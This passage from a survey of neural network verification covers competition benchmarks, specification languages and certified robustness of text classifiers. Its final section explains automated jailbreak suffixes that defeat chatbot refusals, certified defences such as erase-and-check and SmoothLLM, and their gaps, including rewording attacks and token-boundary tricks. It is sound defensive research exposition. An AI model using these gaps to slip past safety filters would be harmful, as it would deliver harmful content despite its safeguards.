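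The largest network was VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its size somewhat overstates what the verifiers achieved, because the difficulty also depends on how much *P* allows to vary. Some of the 18 VGGNet16 instances let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 pixel values change. Most of the other image networks were far smaller. The two classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The ViT benchmark used transformers that were deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters. These transformers labelled only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

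Memory is one limit on the size of network that can be verified. Standard programs for computing straight-line bounds keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the lines on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They spread the weights over two processors and fetched each layer only when the calculation needed it, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They used this method to complete a proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. This kind of saving does not make it feasible to verify chatbots, which run on models with billions of parameters.

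Within these limits, verifiers are now quite good. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108, and two people built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. But verifiers still struggle with harder problems. One benchmark uses six image classifiers that its maker trained to be certifiable. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% overall and 14% for one network.

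Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT finished fourth in the main track even though 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark includes properties with counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks, so a verifier that claims to have proved one of these properties must have a bug.

As with pixel certificates, many of the proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by stating properties of the program code itself. Its 912 test problems use networks with up to 170,000 parameters, about a thousandth the size of VGGNet16.

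### Aircraft advice: inputs that already mean something

The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The benchmark consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter between an aircraft and an intruder, including the distance between them, angles and speeds. It returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

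Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". *P* expresses the "if" condition as an interval for each of the five inputs, such as a narrow range of angles for "directly ahead". *Q* is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

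The linking assumption here is fairly small. The intervals have to match what a pilot would call directly ahead, and the sensors have to be accurate. An aviation engineer can read the intervals and object if they are too narrow. The proof covers every encounter within those intervals, including ones that never appeared in any data.

The property is still weak. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, much as the program that returned an empty list satisfied the sorting specification. The property also concerns only a single piece of advice, and whether two aircraft miss each other depends on what the pilots do and how the aircraft move. But engineers know how to discuss such faults, and they can add further properties in the same vocabulary.

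### Photographs: why the specification is a ball

A network that detects pedestrians for a car takes thousands of brightness values as input, none of which means anything alone. People want to verify that if the picture contains a pedestrian, the network reports one, but nobody knows how to write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels.

Bollig (2026) makes the same point about an animal classifier in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. Specifying the classifier would require a formula for when a picture shows a dog, and if we had one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This argument is informal but similar to Tramèr and colleagues' lemma about aligned distances.

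According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a specification would ideally cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but in most cases that set has no precise definition. Researchers therefore usually substitute a collection of small regions, one around each example picture in a dataset. *P* becomes "every pixel value is within 1/255 of this photograph", and *Q* becomes "the answer is still pedestrian".

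The word "pedestrian" enters this specification only because a person gave one photograph that label. If the verifier succeeds on a thousand photographs, its proof covers only a thousand tiny regions around them, and doesn't extend to a pedestrian who wasn't in any of the photographs. For ACAS Xu, by contrast, a single property covers a whole class of encounters.

### Counting the two kinds in VNN-COMP 2026

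How common is each kind? The competition's organisers don't sort their benchmarks this way, but they publish the makers' descriptions of 23 of the 30, which is enough for a rough count. The classification rule has three parts:

1. A benchmark counts as *pixel robustness* if *P* is a small region of pixel values around one image and *Q* asks for the answer to stay the same.
2. It counts as a property of *named quantities* if every input has a meaning outside the network, such as a speed, an electrical load or a database key, and *Q* states a requirement on the result.
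3. It counts as *learned space* if at least some inputs are coordinates that only another network can interpret.

Artificial problems for testing verifiers, and benchmarks that mix robustness with other properties, have separate rows.

| Kind of specification | Benchmarks | Instances | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel robustness | 9 | 1,075 | Challenging Certified Training, CIFAR-100, CORA, MetaRoom, TinyImageNet, Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, ViT, YOLO |
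| Named quantities | 5 | 541 | ACAS Xu, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf, NN4Sys |
| Learned space | 4 | 1,233 | cGAN, Dist Shift, LinearizeNN, safeNLP |
| Artificial tests | 3 | 192 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench |
| Mixed | 2 | 182 | Collins RUL CNN, Relusplitter |
| No description yet | 7 | 395 | Adaptive Cruise Control, CCTSDB YOLO, Collins Aerospace, Isomorphic ACAS Xu, MalBeWare, Monotonic ACAS Xu, Smart Turn |

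Nine benchmarks cover pixel robustness and five cover named quantities, and the pixel robustness benchmarks have about twice as many instances. The large total for learned space comes almost entirely from safeNLP, a text-classifier benchmark with 1,080 instances.

A few of these classifications are debatable. MetaRoom starts from a named change, a camera moving in a room, but converts it into a range for each pixel, and the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. LinearizeNN has two physical inputs, an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two learned ones. The undescribed benchmarks could affect the counts more. Three of them are named after ACAS Xu or cruise control, so the count for named quantities could rise to eight. At least one other, CCTSDB YOLO, is named after a type of object detector and may well belong with the images.

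Each of the named-quantity benchmarks comes from a field that had its own variables and rules before anyone used a neural network there, so the verification researchers did not have to invent the requirements. In ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and *Q* limits how far its answer may break rules such as the balance of power at each junction. In NN4Sys, networks help to run databases and video streaming, and some properties require a larger input to give a larger output.

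### Borrowing meaning from another network

The learned-space benchmarks are meant to avoid specifying inputs pixel by pixel. In cGAN, one network generates camera images of a vehicle on the road ahead. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network uses the generated image to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the pair as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network.

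This lets us state *P* and *Q* in metres, even though there is an image in between. A proof can cover all distances and settings of the surroundings within given ranges, which is a far more natural set than a ball in pixel space.

This approach requires a new linking assumption, that the generated images resemble what a real camera would capture. If the generator never produces an image of a vehicle in fog, the proof doesn't cover that case. In this benchmark, a network also estimates the distance from the image, so the generator and that network could be consistent with each other but both wrong about a real road.

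Dist Shift works similarly. A generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the property requires a classifier to label all of them correctly. The set is whatever the generator produces from a ball in its learned space, and it is harder to check than the range of rotation angles that Li and colleagues certified.

### The case for better specification languages

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on faster verifiers and neglected the languages in which people write properties. Their main example is VNN-LIB, the standard language for VNN-COMP. A VNN-LIB file states conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the network itself is in a separate file in a format called ONNX. They find four faults in the first version:

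- It can express too little. A file can refer to only one network at a time and cannot mention the neurons inside it. It also has to describe a counterexample, so the writer must turn the property they want into its opposite by hand.
- It is long-winded. Robustness takes one line of mathematics, but for a network with 792 inputs the file runs to a couple of thousand lines.
- It has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a tool reads a file correctly. The ONNX documentation is no better, and describes one of the main operations in image networks in a single vague sentence.
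- It has no way to refer to a dataset, although most image specifications consist of one region for each picture in a dataset.

These faults affect what people can verify. VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines, so the makers of ml4acopf had to build the physics of the power grid into the network being verified. LinearizeNN needed a condition that relates outputs to inputs, so its makers added connections that copy the inputs to the output. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to workarounds that merge several networks into one for verification, because the file that passes the check then differs from the files people run.

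Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers of the new version, announced it on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, in December 2025. Roy and colleagues set out its theory. A query can now involve several networks, or the same network applied to two inputs, and can refer to hidden layers. It also states the numeric type of each input and output. The language has a formal definition, which the team checked in Agda, a system for machine-checked proofs.

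The change seems to have had an effect already. The previous year's competition had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). All of them returned in 2026 along with five new ones. Four of the new benchmarks, including the cruise control benchmark and both new versions of ACAS Xu, exist only in version 2.0.

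Two other languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, work at a higher level and translate into the form that verifiers need. CAISAR can send one specification to many verifiers. Vehicle supports fewer, but it can connect a proved property of a network to a proof about the surrounding program. Both can refer directly to datasets. Someone still has to justify the step from objects in the world to the numbers a network takes as input, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap.

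Richer specifications can also permit some deviations and forbid others. Ordinary robustness treats every change of label as equally bad. Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues also discuss, tolerates a change when the input is close to the boundary between two labels and forbids it elsewhere. The ml4acopf properties let a solution break each rule by up to a set amount.

Degrees of safety are harder to preserve in verification. One of the two datasets behind safeNLP comes from research on grading medical questions to chatbots by risk. To simplify verification, safeNLP reduces those grades to two classes, positive and negative, so a proof about the resulting classifier can't distinguish a mildly risky question from a deadly one.

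Cordeiro and colleagues' argument for better specification languages is strongest where people know what they want to specify but struggle to express it in existing languages, as with the power grid. For images, better languages mostly make the existing assumption easier to see. Their Vehicle example specifies a classifier for handwritten digits in about thirty lines. It defines an image as a 28-by-28 grid of numbers between 0 and 1 and requires the label to stay the same when no number changes by more than ε, but it doesn't describe what a 7 or any other digit looks like.

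## Text classifiers certified against word changes and in embedding space

A small change to a picture can be defined as a small change in pixel brightness, but words have no such numeric scale. Certifying a text classifier, such as a program that labels film reviews positive or negative, therefore requires first deciding which texts count as slightly changed versions of the original. Most researchers define this set by operations on words, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Others turn the text into an embedding and draw a region around it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, list 16 earlier certified methods, of which 12 use changes to words or characters and four use regions around embeddings.

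### Lists of permitted substitutes

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each word in a text a list of permitted substitutes, including the word itself. The perturbation set contains every text formed by choosing one entry from each list, and the certificate proves that the classifier labels all of them correctly.

A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 variants. With Jia and colleagues' lists of allowed words, the median review in IMDB, a standard set of film reviews, has 10³¹ variants, too many for any computer to try.

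Interval bounds cover all the variants at once. A simple classifier might give each word a score and call a review positive if the total is above zero. The worst variant uses the lowest-scoring choice at each position, so 50 look-ups are enough to check all 9.8 million variants.

A neural network represents each word by an embedding. For each number in the embedding, the software finds the smallest and largest value among the five choices. These ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of all five words. The software then passes the ten boxes through the network, much as it would with the ranges in the previous section's two-neuron network. If the correct label is sure to get the highest score, the proof covers every variant.

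The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word. If "good" were (0, 1) and "fine" were (1, 0), their box would include (1, 1). This extra space loosens the bounds, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep the final bound tight and adjust the word representations during training to fit their boxes better. When an attacker chose the substitutes, their networks labelled 75% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for one trained on additional altered reviews.

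Those networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds fail completely on BERT, a widely used transformer, because they widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions.

### Are the substitutes synonyms?

The linking assumption is that every combination of substitutes leaves the correct label unchanged. Jia and colleagues built each word's list of substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in an existing embedding space adjusted to push antonyms apart. They dropped neighbours that were too far away and used a language model to reject substitutes that made the text much less probable. They based the lists on an earlier attack method, whose inventors had found that people usually gave the altered texts the original label.

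Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked such substitutes against WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". "Urge" is also a synonym, but for the sense of pushing for something.

The PWWS attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet without matching the sense of the original word. Of 26,600 swaps examined in news articles, only 20.2% used a synonym in the right sense, while 75.4% used one in the wrong sense. Most of the rest used another form of the same word.

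Lists of nearest neighbours contained even fewer synonyms. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding space included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in the wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the word. Chiang and Lee describe the remaining 27 or so as mostly unrelated.

These figures come from attacks, so they don't directly measure how often a certified defence relies on a bad substitute, but some defences draw on the same sources of substitutes. Jia and colleagues use the same kind of embedding space, but with eight neighbours instead of 30 and with further filters. *CluCERT*, a recent method described at the end of this section, uses both WordNet and embedding neighbours. SAFER, an earlier defence based on randomized smoothing, connects words through chains of substitutes, which groups many unrelated words together, according to *Certified Robustness Against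 Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. SAFER gains some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82%.

Filters are of limited help. Chiang and Lee found that closeness in the adjusted space distinguished right-sense synonyms from antonyms very well, scoring 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it scored only 0.627 at distinguishing right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones.

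On the other hand, a certificate for a classifier only requires the text's label to stay the same, and a bad synonym often doesn't change the label. "I highly urge it" is strange English but still a positive review. WordNet is also a strict test, since a word it doesn't list as a synonym may be harmless in context. So the share of bad synonyms is probably much higher than the share of texts whose label changes.

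How much higher depends on the task. Jia and colleagues also certified classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Casadio and colleagues point out that changing "good" to "best" can alter the right answer in that task. A list of word changes that is safe for film reviews may therefore be unsafe for logical inference.

### Masked words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, a method that doesn't need lists. It is a form of randomized smoothing that randomly hides most of the words in each copy of a text, instead of adding noise to pixels. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same idea to programs that rank documents, explains that this works because, if an attacker alters only a few words, a copy is unlikely to show all of them, and those it does show are usually too few to fool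 the classifier.

The certificate itself needs only a count of the copies that show no altered word. Suppose an article has 40 words and each copy shows four of them. If an attacker replaces five words, the chance that all four visible words are untouched is

C(35, 4) / C(40, 4) = 52,360 / 91,390 ≈ 57.3%,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Those copies are identical to copies of the original article, so the attack can affect at most 42.7% of the votes. If the winning label started with 95% of the votes, it keeps at least 52.3% and still wins. With six replaced words, the guaranteed share drops to 45.7%, so the certificate stops at five.

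Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of short news articles, against any change of five words, and more than half of those in SST2, a set of film reviews, against any change of two. Hiding more words gives larger certificates but lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that on AG News, hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certificate of one word, while hiding 90% gave 91.1% accuracy and a median certificate of five words.

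The proof covers any replacement, so it holds however the attacker finds synonyms. But the perturbation set therefore also includes replacements that reverse the meaning. If "This film was delightful" is certified as positive against any one-word change, the classifier must also call "This film was dreadful" positive. This is excessive invariance again, and filtering the attacker's words can't prevent it, because the certificate doesn't depend on meaning.

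Word changes are less likely to alter the meaning of long texts that repeat their message. An article about a football match will usually still be about the match after someone replaces five words. In a short review, changing one word can change the correct label, so a classifier that is right about every text would often have a radius of zero.

### Insertions and deletions

A certificate that covers only word substitutions doesn't apply to longer texts, so an attacker can get around it by inserting a single word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. In one of the paper's examples, an attack got a spam email past an undefended classifier by inserting two words. The paper's own classifier was certified against up to three edits to the same email, so inserting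 any two words could not have changed its label.

Their method deletes each word of a copy with a fixed probability *p*, then classifies what remains. Suppose the attacker makes *r* edits. With probability at least *p*ʳ, the random deletions remove every word that differs between the two texts, and the remaining words are the same in both. The attack can therefore shift each label's share of the vote by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. The winner loses at most that much and the runner-up gains at most that much, so the label is safe if the winner's lead is more than 2(1 − *p*ʳ). Solving for *r* gives the radius in the paper:

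*r* = ⌊log*ₚ*(1 − lead/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is five words. Even a unanimous vote gives only six.

| Texts | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
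| Spam and ordinary emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Reliable and unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical and real news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews and the emails are about equally long and have the same deletion rate, but the typical email has the maximum radius of six, while the typical review has a radius of two. Accuracy also falls furthest on the reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more likely to depend on single words such as "not". If so, the small radius for reviews is partly a sign that the classifier relies on the right words, and a method that raised it to six would not clearly be better.

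The median perturbation set for the satirical news data contains more than 10⁵⁴ texts. Most of them are gibberish, and some are probably real articles with a crucial word changed, but the certificate doesn't distinguish these from harmless edits.

One certificate addresses the opposite fault, in which a model ignores meaning by keeping its answer after the words that justified it are removed. Casadio and colleagues describe work from 2020 that used interval bounds to verify that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input. This specification catches one form of the fault without a list of synonyms.

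### Regions of embedding space

Researchers can also work with embeddings, where sentences with similar meanings are supposed to lie close together, rather than count word changes. Casadio and colleagues apply this approach to laws that require chatbots to admit they are not human. People can ask whether they are talking to a chatbot in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?", and a list of word substitutions would not turn one of these questions into the other.

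In their system, a language model turns each question into an embedding, and a small neural network decides whether the user is asking if the system is a robot. If so, a separate program could give a fixed, truthful answer. The researchers verify only the small network. They choose a region of embedding space around a known question and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives every point in the region the same label. The safeNLP problems in the verification competition came from this line of work.

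Any sentence whose embedding falls in a verified region is certain to get that region's label. This proof is useful for sentences that nobody has typed yet, since for an existing sentence it would be easier to run the network. It therefore matters whether new sentences actually fall in the region.

Every sentence has an embedding, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and there is no way to run the language model backwards to list the sentences in a region. A verified region might therefore contain no new sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the *embedding gap*.

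A verified region might also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a chatbot called Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If both sentences fall in the same verified region, the proof guarantees that the network treats the second as a question about being a robot, even though it isn't one.

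### Small cubes and boxes around variants

Casadio and colleagues compared two ways of drawing regions. The first lets every number in a sentence's embedding change by up to ε, which gives a cube around the embedding, often called an ε-ball. The second generates variants of the sentence, embeds them, rotates the space so that the box will fit more tightly, and draws the smallest box that contains them all.

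They measured what they call *verifiability*, the share of regions that a verifier could prove, and *generalisability*, the share of newly generated variants that fell inside any region. ERAN and Marabou are both verifiers, but only Marabou is complete. The medical data consists of questions that a chatbot should recognise as requests for medical advice.

| Data | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
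|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical questions | Box around reworded sentences | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

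The smallest cubes had excellent verification results, but for the medical questions they contained just 10 of 11,209 new variants. When the cubes were made ten times wider, they contained far more variants, but most of them could no longer be proved. The boxes did better than cubes of roughly similar volume because they extend in the directions in which wording varies. When the researchers also trained the network to be stable inside the boxes, Marabou proved 45.12% of them for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical ones.

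The last column of the table counts variants in all regions, including those the verifier couldn't prove, so it overstates how many variants the guarantees cover. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified regions, which for their best networks contained 21.65% of variants of the robot questions and 70.6% of variants of the medical questions. However, they drew the regions around variants from the same collection, so a verified region contains its own variants almost automatically. Neither experiment shows how many questions from real users would fall inside the regions.

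### How often the wrong sentences get in

The third measure, *embedding error*, is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues checked whether verified boxes contained variants of sentences that were not about robots or medicine. In the worst result, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) did, and they found no errors for the medical questions. One of the wrong-class sentences they found inside a box was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?"

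This is encouraging, but the 0.09% leaves out an important kind of error. It rests on the assumption that every variant of a robot question is still a robot question, so a rewording that has lost the original meaning goes into the box without being counted as an error. The researchers' own check with human annotators casts doubt on that assumption. Two people judged 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One thought the original label was now wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%, though they often disagreed about which. The figures for typing errors and small word changes were much lower, at 1% and 5%.

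Vicuna also had trouble with medical questions, turning "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period" and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Discarding variants with a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the original made the boxes easier to verify, but Casadio and colleagues note that the scores indicated far more similarity than their annotators found.

They limit the damage by proving only that the network will recognise the dangerous class of question. A sentence that falls in a region by mistake therefore causes an unnecessary reminder that the chatbot is a machine, or an unnecessary refusal to give medical advice. The mistake would be much worse if the region were supposed to contain only safe questions, because the proof would then guarantee that a dangerous question gets through.

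### *CluCERT*: filtering by meaning before counting words

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to bring meaning into a word-change certificate for large language models. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the software keeps only the most important ones.
2. The software makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words with substitutes from WordNet and from embedding neighbours.
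3. It embeds the copies, groups similar ones together, and discards those outside the largest group.
4. The model being certified labels the remaining copies, and the software computes a radius from the votes.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model, the average radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK.

The filter affects which copies vote, but the radius is still a number of changed words. The certificate is said to cover every text within that many changes of the shortened input, whether or not the changes keep the meaning. It does not straightforwardly cover changes to the original text, because changing one word there might lead the language model to keep a different set of words.

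Wang and colleagues also certify answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an average radius of 1.16. If a problem about a girl who buys five apples has a radius of one, and "five" is in the shortened text, the certificate guarantees that the model will give the same answer when "five" is changed to "six". A model that solves the problems correctly would have to change its answer, so a larger radius is a reason to worry here.

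The filter may not detect changes in meaning very well either. It relies on the similarity of sentence embeddings, and Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered such similarity scores about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

The proof also has problems. The bound on how far the votes can shift includes a factor γ for how often a visible altered word changes the label. Setting γ to 1 would be safe, but Wang and colleagues estimate it by the winning label's share of the vote, assuming that the label is independent of which words are visible. This assumption is least plausible for the words that most affect the label, which are the ones an attacker will target. The bound also applies to the votes of all the copies, but the software computes the radius from the votes that remain after filtering. So the reported radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

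The method did make attacks harder in tests on Vicuna, and those results don't depend on the proof. On AG News, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against this method, compared with 47.1% against RanMASK.

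## Certified defences against prompts that defeat a chatbot's refusals

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply anyway. In 2023 researchers showed that a program could produce jailbreaks automatically by finding a short string, usually gibberish, to add to the end of a request. A single string could work for many requests and several models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 with 20 added tokens.

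A certificate suits attacks of this kind because they keep the harmful request word for word and only add to it. The defence only has to remove or disrupt the added text, whereas the certificates for film reviews had to decide which rewordings keep the meaning.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues remove it. Their method, erase-and-check, puts a filter in front of the chatbot, where a filter is any program that labels a text harmful or safe. For a chosen limit *d*, it works as follows:

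1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The software deletes the last token and the filter checks what is left. This repeats until *d* tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any of these texts as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

Suppose a harmful request has 15 tokens, an attacker adds 20 more, and *d* is 20. The filter checks 21 texts, and the last of them is the original request with nothing added. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system will reject the attacked prompt, whatever the 20 tokens were. That is the whole proof. For any collection of harmful prompts *P*, and any suffix *s* of at most *d* tokens,

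share of prompts *P* + *s* that the system rejects ≥ share of prompts *P* that the filter flags.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no adversarial text added, so measuring it doesn't require running an attack. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, and it flagged 92% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. They also trained DistilBERT, a small model, for the job, and it flagged all of its 120 test prompts.

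There is a good case for erase-and-check. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without the erasing step, 12 added tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. With the erasing step, the rate provably stays at 100% for every suffix of up to *d* tokens, including suffixes from attacks not yet invented. Some earlier defences looked for gibberish, and attackers responded with natural-looking suffixes. Erase-and-check deletes both kinds. It also avoids a weakness of majority voting, in which an attacker wins by swinging half of the votes, because it rejects a prompt if any one of the texts it checks is flagged.

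The software has to check far more texts if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. To cover one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere, it has to try deleting every such block, which for a 30-token prompt means checking 411 texts instead of 21. To cover just six scattered tokens, it has to try deleting every set of up to six, which means checking 768,212 texts. With scattered tokens, even the small filter took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

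### What the filter counts as harmful

Erase-and-check relies on its filter to decide what is harmful. DistilBERT got its perfect score on AdvBench prompts, and Kumar and colleagues had trained and validated it on the other 400 prompts in that collection. The filter might flag far fewer requests for a kind of harm that AdvBench doesn't contain, and the certificate would then guarantee only that lower rate. If the filter misses a request in German, the system can miss it too, with or without a suffix.

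A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%. The certificate doesn't cover harmless prompts, so defenders have to test those separately. With *d* at 20, the system accepted about 97% of a set of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Raising *d* gives the filter more texts to check, and more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

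Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a suffix of 20 tokens is enough to make a harmful query safe, for example by asking the chatbot to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still reject the prompt. This is another case of excessive invariance, but a minor one, since the only loss is an unanswered question.

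A more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding a suffix. Deleting parts of a reworded prompt may never leave a text that the filter recognises as harmful. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

The guarantee also has a small gap because the theorem assumes an attacker adds tokens to the request's tokens, but users type characters. If a request ends in "house" and an attacker types "hold" straight after it, the model may read "household" as a single token, and deleting whole tokens then never leaves exactly the original request. Deleting characters instead would fix this but require more checks.

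### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

SmoothLLM tries to break the suffix without finding it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, noticed that machine-made suffixes are brittle, and that changing a tenth of the characters in one usually stops it working. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and change a random *q*% of the characters in each.
2. Have the chatbot answer every copy.
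3. Have a judge, such as a list of key phrases or another model, decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

SmoothLLM resembles randomized smoothing, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images holds for any classifier and gives a radius calculated from the votes. SmoothLLM's theorem requires the suffix to be *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed and succeeds otherwise.

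Let α be the chance that one altered copy gets a safe answer. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α^*t* · (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*),

where *t*, the number of safe answers, runs from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*. With five copies and α = 0.8, the chances of three, four and five safe answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the vote is safe with probability 0.942. With α = 0.1, the same sum gives 0.009. The theorem is the same in both cases and only the assumption has changed. In the second case voting actually makes things worse, because a single copy would have been safe 10% of the time.

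The assumed *k* determines α. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If *k* is 5, about 99% of copies have enough changes to break the attack, but if *k* is 17, no copy does, and the formula gives a probability of zero.

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all of the attacks it was designed for. Without a defence, machine-made suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. They succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model when SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt, each with randomly replaced characters. The attacker's program queried the model about 256,000 times to make one suffix, while the defence needs at most 20 or so queries per prompt. Fluent jailbreaks written by another language model were harder to stop. Their success rate only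 halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, but fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

Changing characters in the prompt also makes ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier changes, the chatbot often replied that the question made no sense. Several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak, which can make the vote unreliable.

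### Replacing *k* with a measured probability

The k-unstable condition turns out to be too neat. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the success rate fell quickly, then levelled off above zero. For machine-made suffixes on Llama 2, with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

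success rate after *i* changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376*i*) + 0.013.

On this curve, about 1.3% of attempts succeed however many characters change.

They therefore replace the condition with a weaker one. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, when at least *k* of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. The voting formula stays as it was, and the new bound on α is

α ≥ (1 − ε) × the probability that at least *k* changes land in the suffix.

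In the worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05 and wants the vote to be safe at least 95% of the time. The curve drops below 0.05 at six changes, so *k* is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the software alters 24 characters. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93, and ten copies are more than enough to meet the 95% target.

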